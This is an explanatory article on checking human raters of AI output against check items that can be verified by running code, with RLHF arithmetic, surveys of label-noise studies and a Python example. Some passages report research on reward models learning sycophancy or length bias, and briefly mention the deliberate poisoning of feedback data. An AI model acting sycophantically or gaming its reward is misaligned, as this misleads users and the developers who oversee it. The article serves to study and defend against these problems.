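# Checking human raters of AI output against results that can be verified by running code

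## Human raters in AI training and the idea of checking them

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge what the models write. Research papers call these people annotators, labelers or raters. A rater typically reads a request and two answers to it, then marks the better answer. Developers train models on tens of thousands of these choices, so the resulting models depend partly on whether the raters paid attention and understood what they were reading.

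For most requests, nobody can prove which of two answers is better. Code is a partial exception, because a developer can run both answers against tests and see which one works. The developer can therefore place tasks with a known right answer among a rater's ordinary tasks and compare the rater's choices with the test results. Such a task is called a check item (a "gold question" in older papers), and the set of right answers is the answer key.

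### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Training on raters' judgements is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. First, the developer trains a language model on good answers written by people, so that it learns to follow instructions. Raters then compare answers from the model, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the reward model scores new answers from the language model, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

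The survey's running example is a user who asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the rater prefers it. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. The pair does not record the reason for the choice. The rater may have known the right name, liked the longer answer, or clicked on the second box out of habit, and the reward model learns the same thing in each case.

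A reward model gives every answer a single number, r. To connect these numbers with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The formula allows for some disagreement, since the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins, but it has no term for who the rater was. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adding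 one that reflects how well each annotator's feedback is expected to match that person's true preferences.

An instruction-following model can depend on the judgments of a small number of people. For InstructGPT, an early model of this kind from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team turned every ranking into all the pairs it contained. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a contractor who ranked nine answers without reading them could add 36 worthless pairs to the data. A few people also tend to do much of the work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's account of its early assistant, reports that roughly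 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data the team had at the time of its first review, an average of about 4% each.

In the final stage the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes an answer and receives the following quantity, which training tries to make large:

r(answer) − β · log( p_now(answer) / p_start(answer) )

Here p_now is the probability the model now gives to the answer, p_start is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more the model's probability for an answer has risen, the higher the reward needed to offset the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and heavy training can push a language model towards answers that score well without being any better. Raters' mistakes can pass through the reward model into the finished model in this way, though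 how much harm they do depends on their kind and number.

### Five kinds of unreliable rater

A careless rater guesses on some or all tasks. The resulting errors favor neither answer in a pair. Someone who reads half the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest will pick the right answer at most 75% of the time. But raters can easily seem careless when they are not. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead web links, which the workers could have discovered with one click, but the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

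An unskilled rater makes an effort but does well only on easy pairs and falls towards chance on hard ones. Attention checks will not find this problem. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers from AI assistants. The study included attention checks, yet the average worker's scores agreed only weakly with the others', with an alpha of 0.320 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers suspected that the cause was limited knowledge of the subject or too little time on each task.

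A biased rater can be attentive, competent and perfectly consistent, but follows a rule that has little to do with quality, such as preferring the longer answer or the one on the left. The resulting errors add up in one direction, whereas a guesser's would partly cancel. Whole groups of raters can share a habit. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, raters from one supplier gave mostly firm verdicts while those from another clustered around a tie. They suggested that the supplier's staff training or easier prompts might explain the difference, but could not determine which.

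Some raters hand the work to an AI system and submit its verdict as their own. Projects differ on whether raters may use AI help. Wang and colleagues banned language-model tools, whereas Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, let annotators consult AI assistants and forbade only full reliance on them. When raters hide their use of AI, the developer mistakes the AI's judgement for a human one. The AI's verdicts may be quite accurate, so these raters are hard to catch with an answer key.

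The last kind of rater knows which answer is better but chooses the worse one, out of malice or to steer the model. A rater who did this every time would score far below 50%, which guessing would almost never produce over many tasks. A rater who lied only on selected topics would have an ordinary overall score.

Two careful raters can also disagree because they want different things. One engineer may like a short function and another a longer one with comments, and neither has made a mistake. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each pair of research reports and let the majority decide. Such a vote settles the label, but it cannot show whether an outvoted expert made a mistake or wanted something else from a report. People do not reliably agree even with their own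 earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. Where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they chose the same side in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 58.6%. The sample is small, and the comparisons concerned a personal matter, how an assistant should use its memory of the user. Still, a developer who treated every departure from the majority as a fault would penalize raters for differences that also appear when the same person repeats a comparison.

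### What agreement between raters can tell a developer

Without an answer key, early projects measured how often two people made the same choice. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often paid labelers choosing between two summaries agreed with one another and with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among contractors who had passed a screening test and among a second group who had not taken it. Bai and colleagues picked workers for the quality of their writing and let them apply their own idea of helpfulness. More recently, in *TaP* (2025), people judged 300 samples from an automated pipeline for preference data.

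| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labelers with labelers | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labelers with researchers | 73% ± 3% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened contractors with one another | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | unscreened contractors with one another | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
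| *TaP* | annotators with annotators | close to 80% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the projects by agreement rate. Within *Learning to summarize from human feedback* alone, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers and the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. In every project in the table, raters disagreed on at least a fifth of the pairs. Screening did not obviously help, since the contractors OpenAI had not screened agreed with one another more often than those it had.

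Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure for the code in their dataset, a weighted kappa of 0.897, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements on each task and discarding tasks on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore describes agreement within the filtered data and does not measure how often software engineers agree about code.

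Raters may also disagree because of the question or instructions the developer gives them. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety together in one verdict. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), where the raters were experts paid $250 an hour, better instructions raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 0.61 to 0.75.

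Agreement rates cannot distinguish rater error from honest differences in taste. Suppose that every pair had a right answer and that two raters erred independently at the same rate. Agreement of about 73% would then mean that each rater was right 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). But agreement would also be about 73% if the raters never erred and 55% of the pairs were matters of taste on which people split evenly.

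High agreement between raters is also weak evidence that their labels are good. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that the standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for high-quality labels. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly, and two who pass their work to chatbots agree nearly perfectly. *TaP* reports agreement above 90% among language models, well above the figure for humans.

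### Gold questions before and after RLHF

Checking workers' answers against known ones was already common in crowdsourcing, which distributes small paid tasks to strangers over the internet. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave five language tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, and used experts' existing answers to the same items as a gold standard. On one task, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, individual accuracy varied widely, and the researchers worried about people who did a lot of work badly.

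They kept these workers and used a small set of expert answers to estimate how each worker responded when the true answer was yes and when it was no. They then weighted each worker's votes accordingly. In a simpler version of the method, the weight is log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the worker's accuracy. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2. Someone who guesses gets zero, and someone who is right 30% of the time gets −0.8, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. Compared with a plain majority vote, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events.

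The same study shows that experts' answer keys can be wrong. On one item, about the meaning of the word "president", nine out of ten workers voted against the key's answer. The researchers rechecked the item and found that the key was incorrect.

Gold questions also take experts a long time to write. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues addressed this by using a program to generate them, so that no one had to write each one by hand.

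The practice was hard to apply to AI feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, particularly when two outputs were similar, and that low agreement made it harder for the supplier, Scale AI, to control quality. Researchers used their own labels as the answer key instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the summary project trained its labelers closely and gave them feedback, reaching 77% ± 2% agreement with the researchers, and how the screening for InstructGPT favoured labelers who agreed with researchers. These labels are a weak answer key because researchers also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues cite the summary project's figure for agreement between researchers, which is only 73% ± 4%, so a labeler who disagrees with one researcher may well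 agree with another.

Other projects have checked their raters in other ways. Bai and colleagues spot-checked their workers' writing, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges, and banned a few people for very poor data. *Safe RLHF* inspected 10% of the labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behaviour. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) is specifically about how to assess preference annotators and give them an incentive to do well.

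No AI laboratory appears to have published a system that tests its raters against the results of running code, though a laboratory could use one without saying so. The nearest published practice is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where annotators who judge code have an AI model execute it before they give their verdict. The results help the annotators reach the right answer, but nobody uses them to score the annotators.

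### Why ask a person when the code can be run

For much of what counts as correctness, developers have concluded that paying people to judge answers seems wasteful when a program can establish which answer works. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, and the result serves directly as the reward. That part of the training involves no raters and needs no reward model.

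Tests cover only what someone has written a test for. Wang and colleagues asked their raters, who had worked as software engineers, whether code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established style, and a test suite measures neither. Code can also pass every test and still miss what the user wanted, for instance by rewriting a whole file when the user asked for a one-line repair. Much programming help comes with no tests at all, such as an explanation of an error message or advice on how to organise a project. Outside programming, automatic checking is harder still. Lv and colleagues used human experts because no automatic method could verify a long research report, and Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are hard to formalise. In 2025 Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still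 hiring human specialists to label data, although these companies had the strongest models.

The developer needs raters for work that no program can judge, so it cannot see whether they are judging that work well. It can address this problem with check items made from code. The developer takes pairs of programs in which one passes the tests and the other fails, mixes them with the other items, and counts how often the rater picks the one that passes. Because it already knows the correct answers, it pays for these ratings mainly to learn about the rater rather than to use them as training data.

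How well a rater's results on check items predict their work on other tasks depends on what is wrong with the rater. The inference is fairly strong for carelessness, because someone who clicks without reading can't be careful on the check items alone if those items look like all the others. It is weaker for skill, because an engineer who is good at spotting bugs may be a poor judge of whether an explanation is clear, and the reverse. The instructions also matter. A rater who is asked which program is correct and picks the one that fails has made an error. But a rater asked which answer they would rather receive might reasonably choose a readable program with a small, easily fixed fault over a tangled one that runs, and a developer who marked that choice wrong would be scoring the rater's taste.

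## How rater errors change a reward model

Wrong choices by raters carry the same weight in a reward model's training as right ones. The harm they do depends mainly on whether they favour a particular kind of answer. Random errors narrow the gap between the model's scores for better and worse answers but usually leave the better answer ahead. If the errors consistently favour one kind of answer, the model can score the worse answer higher, and more labels from the same raters will not correct this.

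### Random errors shrink the scores

Take two programs, A and B, of which A is the better, and let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers A. Suppose that the recorded choice is sometimes the reverse of the one a careful rater would have made, and that this happens with the same probability, ε, on every pair. This probability is the flip rate. A label in favour of A can then come about in two ways. Either a careful rater would have chosen A and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or a careful rater would have chosen B and a flip turned the choice into A, which has probability ε(1 − p). Together they give the probability of a recorded preference for A:

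p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

The same equation can be written as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). A's lead over an even split shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, but A stays ahead as long as ε is below one half.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p′ is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference is the log-odds of the probability, ln(p / (1 − p)). The difference between A and B therefore falls by more than half, from 2.20 to 1.05, but their ranking is unchanged.

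A rater who guesses on every task has a flip rate of 0.5, because a coin toss matches a careful judgement half the time. A rater who judges a share η of the tasks carefully (the care rate) and guesses on the rest has a flip rate of (1 − η)/2. If five raters in a pool of 100 guess on everything and everyone does the same amount of work, the pool's flip rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.88.

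| Flip rate ε | p′ when p = 0.9 | Score difference | Labels needed for a close pair (no flips = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |

The last column follows from ordinary sampling error. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead reduced by the factor 1 − 2ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be detected as reliably. This is only a rough guide for a reward model, because the model also learns about each pair from similar pairs. By this estimate, 100 labels from the pool with five guessers give about as much information as 90 labels from careful raters. If the developer found the five and discarded their labels, 95 labels from careful raters would remain, a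 modest gain.

Random errors also make large and very large differences in quality harder to distinguish. No recorded preference can exceed 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.2 the score difference cannot exceed 1.39. For a pair on which 99% of careful raters would agree, the score difference falls from 4.60 to 1.35, close to the 1.05 for a pair on which 90% would agree. The reward model still scores both losing programs lower, but it has largely lost the information that one is much worse than the other.

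### Systematic errors can reverse the ranking

Now suppose that in one programming language the raters often see a plain program that works next to a polished one that does not. Careful raters choose the working program 90% of the time. Other raters, who always choose the polished one, supply half the labels. The recorded preference for the working program is then

p′ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

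This gives a score difference of −0.20, so the reward model learns to rank the broken program higher. If the same raters had guessed at random, p′ would have been 0.70 and the model would still have ranked the working program higher. In this example, the ranking reverses once the biased raters supply more than about 44% of the labels.

That share is hard to reach across a whole project but easy to reach in a small part of it. About 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's early data, and two or three people could end up labeling all the pairs in a less common programming language. Suppose the share is reached in one such language, which makes up 4% of the project's pairs, and careful raters label everything else. The average recorded preference for the right answer across the project is then 0.882, almost exactly what five guessers in 100 raters would produce. A developer who watched only the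 average could not tell a slight loss of precision everywhere from a reversed ranking in one language.

The calculation is a special case of a formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use for a different problem in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted, the recorded preference is (1 − f)p₀ + f·p_shift, where p₀ is the preference without the shift and p_shift is the preference with it. They are concerned that raters under strain, for instance after reading a lot of distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no experimental results yet. Most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is much less about people who compare answers.

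Their arithmetic applies to a shared bias from any cause. If a fifth of the labels shifts by 15 percentage points, the total shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels reduces random error but doesn't remove this shift. Shared working conditions also make a pool of raters less varied than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters if judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI output.

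A rater's fixed habit can cause a systematic error in the reward model only if it depends on something in the answers themselves, such as length or polish. If the software shuffles the sides, always choosing the left-hand answer has the same effect as guessing, because the better answer is on the left half the time and the reward model isn't given the answer's position. A preference for length or polish can be learned, but it leads to wrong labels only where it conflicts with quality. For example, a rater who prefers polished programs will be right whenever the polished program is also the one that works.

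*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates rater errors that are more common on pairs with a high value of some feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features were normally distributed, the learned direction of preference was as accurate as it was under random label flips. For skewed features, which it treats separately, the paper measures errors in both direction and size.

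Raters who pass their work to an AI system are likely to cause systematic errors rather than random ones, because people who use the same chatbot will share its mistakes. An unskilled rater's errors may be random if they guess on hard pairs, or systematic if they regularly mistake the worse answer for the better one. Deliberate poisoning of feedback is an extreme form of systematic error.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

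Researchers usually study label noise by reversing some of the labels in an existing dataset and training a reward model on the result. They control the errors they add but not the ones already in the dataset, and estimates of how common those are vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that finds suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each dataset.

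The figure was 39% for HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) estimates the noise in the same dataset at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. But if both groups erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time, though some of that may be honest disagreement.

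Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, where accuracy is the share of unseen pairs on which the preferred answer scores higher. The lower end of that range is worse than it looks, because a model whose best accuracy was 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random.

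In the same experiments, as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the probabilities that the models gave to the preferred answers moved closer to 0.5, as the formula predicts. Accuracy survived because most of these probabilities did not cross 0.5. On one dataset the noise improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the noise lowered its confidence.

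A theorem in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives conditions for this kind of robustness. It applies to a language model trained for a limited number of steps on preference pairs with randomly flipped labels. If the two kinds of answer are far enough apart in the model's internal representation and there are enough samples, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. The gap between that flip rate and one half is proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of samples. When the two kinds of answer are closer together, the model needs many more samples. At a flip rate of exactly one half, its expected error is one half.

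Wu measured how label errors affect both accuracy and score differences. He trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, randomly swapping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels. Relative to training on the original labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10%, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. The average score difference between the preferred and the rejected answer (the margin) shrank much sooner, halving by a swap rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

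The formula predicts a halving point of about 19% for a pair with p = 0.9, and up to 25% for closer pairs. The smaller model's halving point is fairly close to these predictions, but the larger model tolerated more errors than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that the formula assumes a model that fits the recorded probabilities exactly, whereas Wu trained each model on the data only once.

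A small fall in accuracy can also hide larger changes in how a reward model ranks answers. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ordered about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because the changes nearly cancelled, with roughly 6% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even random errors can therefore favour one kind of answer, because a model that can learn less about quality relies more on features that are easy to learn.

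In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the widest margins left the scores largely unchanged, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models. This is surprising because, according to the formula, a wrong label on a close pair should matter little. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns most from close pairs, but he did not test this separately. The result suggests that raters who fail only on hard pairs may do more harm than their overall error rate implies. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs, whereas a rater who guessed on them would get half of them right.

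Good raters' choices can still become wrong labels if the software records them incorrectly. The same study asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers. Four times each, it showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked for their reasons. They noticed the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases. Real annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen, which might make a switch easier to spot, but developers still can't count on raters to notice recording errors. Wu gives an example of such a software fault from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by AI models. Correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the release.

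The size of a rater's mistake also matters when raters say how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced labels with a random level from the seven in one condition, and moved labels one level up or down with equal probability in the other. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

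| Share of labels altered | Replaced at random: accuracy | Replaced at random: preferences reversed | Moved by one level: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 11% | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 21% | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 32% | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 43% | 0.846 |

The column of reversed preferences is calculated from the study's design. Three of the seven levels favour the other answer, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences. A 25% noise rate in this study is therefore much milder than a 25% flip rate in the others.

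The one-level movement goes up as often as down, although Afsharrad and colleagues call it a systematic shift. It also cannot reverse a preference, since a slight preference can at most become a tie. Its small effect on the reward model is therefore not surprising, and the result does not apply to raters who all lean the same way. The scores in the last column rise and fall by up to four points without any trend, so the drop from 0.843 to 0.804 under random replacement may also be partly due to chance.

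These results also provide little evidence about code. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the reward model trained on unaltered labels picked the better answer in the code category 51.5% of the time. That is hardly above the 50% expected by chance, so noise in the labels could barely lower its accuracy.

### From the reward model to the language model

A reward model with shrunken scores may still be useful if it ranks answers correctly. In the final stage of training, the effect of a score difference depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard result that the ideal language model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a quantity proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. An error that adds Δr to the score difference between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by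 e^(Δr/β).

A small bias can therefore have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but biased raters choose the polished one 53% of the time. The reward model then scores the polished answer 0.12 higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal language model raises the odds of the polished answer by a factor of 3.3. The same happens for every request where the raters' bias applies.

If random errors halved every score difference, the effect would be the same as doubling β, and the developer could restore the original behaviour by halving β. In practice the correction would only be approximate, because flipped labels compress large differences more than small ones. Lowering β does not help against a systematic error, because it also strengthens the effect of the bias.

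In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how bias in raters' preferences can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if, among the answers the starting model would give, those that endorse the user's belief receive a higher average reward than the others. They show when rater bias creates such a gap. In their computational experiments, gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tried.

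*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of how random flips affect the final model. The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter language model to summarise posts and hold a dialogue, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, then corrupted them. They also used that reward model to judge whether the trained model's answers beat those of the model before training.

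As noise increased, the share of answers that won (the win rate) fell slowly at first and then quickly. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point loss, which is often quoted by itself, applies only to data that is already close to random. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time, and training made it worse only at 50%. Strengthening the penalty did not help and sometimes hurt, which fits the idea that random noise already acts like a stronger penalty.

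Wu tested his reward models without training a language model any further. For each of 200 prompts he generated 64 answers, had a reward model pick the best, and scored the winner with the reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing this way gained 0.335 points when the labels were intact and almost nothing when half were swapped. The reward models trained on swapped labels must have ranked the answers worse, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change which answer wins. Yet each model's own scores for its winners rose as the number of candidates grew, even with 50% of labels swapped, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

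Pan and colleagues flipped labels in a safety dataset, trained reward models on it, and used those reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. A language model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.727 on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, when trained with an ordinary reward model, and 0.745 when trained with one designed to ignore suspicious labels. On FFT, another safety test, it scored 0.217 with the ordinary reward model and 0.268 with the other. The comparison does not include a language model trained on the unflipped labels, so it does not measure the full effect of the flipped ones.

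### Why the results seem to conflict

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point in one study, while ten more points of noise lowered win rate by up to 30 points in another. The difference comes mostly from the range of noise levels each study examined. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.1 removes a fifth of the lead in p′, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 removes all that is left. Wu, and Gao and colleagues, both found that the damage grows faster as the flip rate approaches 50%.

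Pairwise accuracy and win rate also respond to different things. Pairwise accuracy records only which answer scored higher, so it hardly changes while the margins shrink. It also tends to understate the damage when the test labels contain errors, because random errors pull measured accuracy towards one half, by the same formula as before. If a quarter of the test labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, measured accuracy moves only half as much as real accuracy, so a measured drop of 0.9 points means a real drop of 1.8. Win rate depends on the answers a language model produces after being trained towards high scores. This training favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs gives only a limited idea of how often that will happen.

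The studies disagree most sharply about whether the type of error matters. Gao and colleagues concluded that the damage depends on the amount of noise, not its type. They compared labels flipped at a constant rate, labels flipped more often on close pairs, and labels flipped by random errors in the reward. None of these favours a particular kind of answer. Wu kept the amount of noise at 30% and found a very large difference between flipping the closest pairs and flipping the clearest ones. The two findings are compatible if the type of error matters only once the errors are concentrated enough to teach the model something consistent.

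None of these experiments directly tests raters who prefer a polished but broken program. The evidence that such raters do the most damage comes mainly from the arithmetic, together with the analysis of sycophancy. The arithmetic is hard to dispute where a few raters supply most of the labels in one area, but how often this happens in real projects is unknown. A direct test would give a minority of simulated raters one shared preference, train a language model on the resulting rewards, and compare it with one trained on data with the same number of random errors.

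## Building check items whose answer a program can establish

A developer can make check items from code in five steps:

1. Choose a request that tests can settle.
2. Obtain one program that passes the tests and one that fails.
3. Run both several times in an isolated environment.
4. Make sure that length and style do not give away the answer.
5. Place the pair, unmarked, among the rater's ordinary tasks.

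The tests may themselves be faulty, so the developer also has to examine the answer key before judging anyone by it.

### Choosing a request and two programs

A suitable request specifies what the program must do for every valid input. Tests can establish whether a function returns the elements that two lists share, in ascending order and without repeats, but not whether a web page looks more modern. The request should also specify which inputs are valid. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that descriptions in coding benchmarks were often too vague about this, such as whether a number had to be positive. They added explicit conditions to each task, such as "n must be greater than 0", which a program can check before it runs a test. Without such conditions, two careful raters can read the same request differently and choose different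 programs.

Programming competition problems are convenient because they come with precise rules, tests and many past solutions. But they look unlike most users' requests, so a rater may recognise them as checks. A rater who pastes a well-known public problem into a chatbot may also get the published solution back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models could reproduce the published fixes for some tasks in a public benchmark. Writing tests for requests from the project itself takes more work but avoids both weaknesses.

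The simplest way to obtain the two programs is to have a language model answer the request many times and test every answer. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, did this to train AI models that judge code without running it. They generated 50 programs for each of 4,903 competition problems and assembled lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test. The wrong programs passed at most half of the tests in the easy lists and between 70% and 90% in the hard lists. A developer can vary the difficulty of check items in the same way, using easy items to check whether a rater is reading at all and hard ones to test skill as well.

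The developer can also plant a bug in a correct program. In mutation testing, which Liu and colleagues use to measure how good a set of tests is, software makes one small change to a program, such as turning "<" into "≤", to see whether the tests catch it. A changed program that fails the tests could serve as the wrong half of a check item. The two programs would differ only by that change, so the rater could not use length or style to tell which is correct. However, planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes language models make, in which case a rater's success in finding them would be weaker evidence of how well the rater does ordinary work.

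### A pair with a hidden bug

One task in HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of 164 small Python tasks, is to find the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. Liu and colleagues found a bug in ChatGPT's solution that the benchmark's own tests had missed. Program B below is a shortened function with the same bug, and program A is a correct one of similar length.

```python
# Program A
def common(l1, l2):
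    shared = set(l1) & set(l2)
    return sorted(shared)

# Program B
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line of Program B can undo its sorting, because a Python set does not keep its elements in order. Program B may still look more thorough than the other program, since it sorts the elements and then seems to make sure that none is repeated.

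| First list | Second list | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three inputs come from HumanEval and the last from Liu and colleagues' extended tests. Program B gets the first three right by luck. In a small set, the standard version of Python places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 1 to 7 therefore come out in ascending order, but 8, whose remainder is 0, comes out first.

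Both programs pass the first three tests, so those tests alone don't establish a right answer for the pair. Adding the fourth test makes A the right answer. A rater who knows that sets are unordered can see that A is right without running anything, but one who tries both programs on a few small numbers will see identical results and may call them equal.

### Running the programs

Generated code can be harmful, and its behaviour can depend on the machine it runs on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a suitable environment for running such code, used for a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own libraries and no network access. Epoch AI also removes the project's later history so that a model cannot look up the human solution. Running a check item in the same kind of container keeps its result from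 changing when a website goes down or a library releases a new version.

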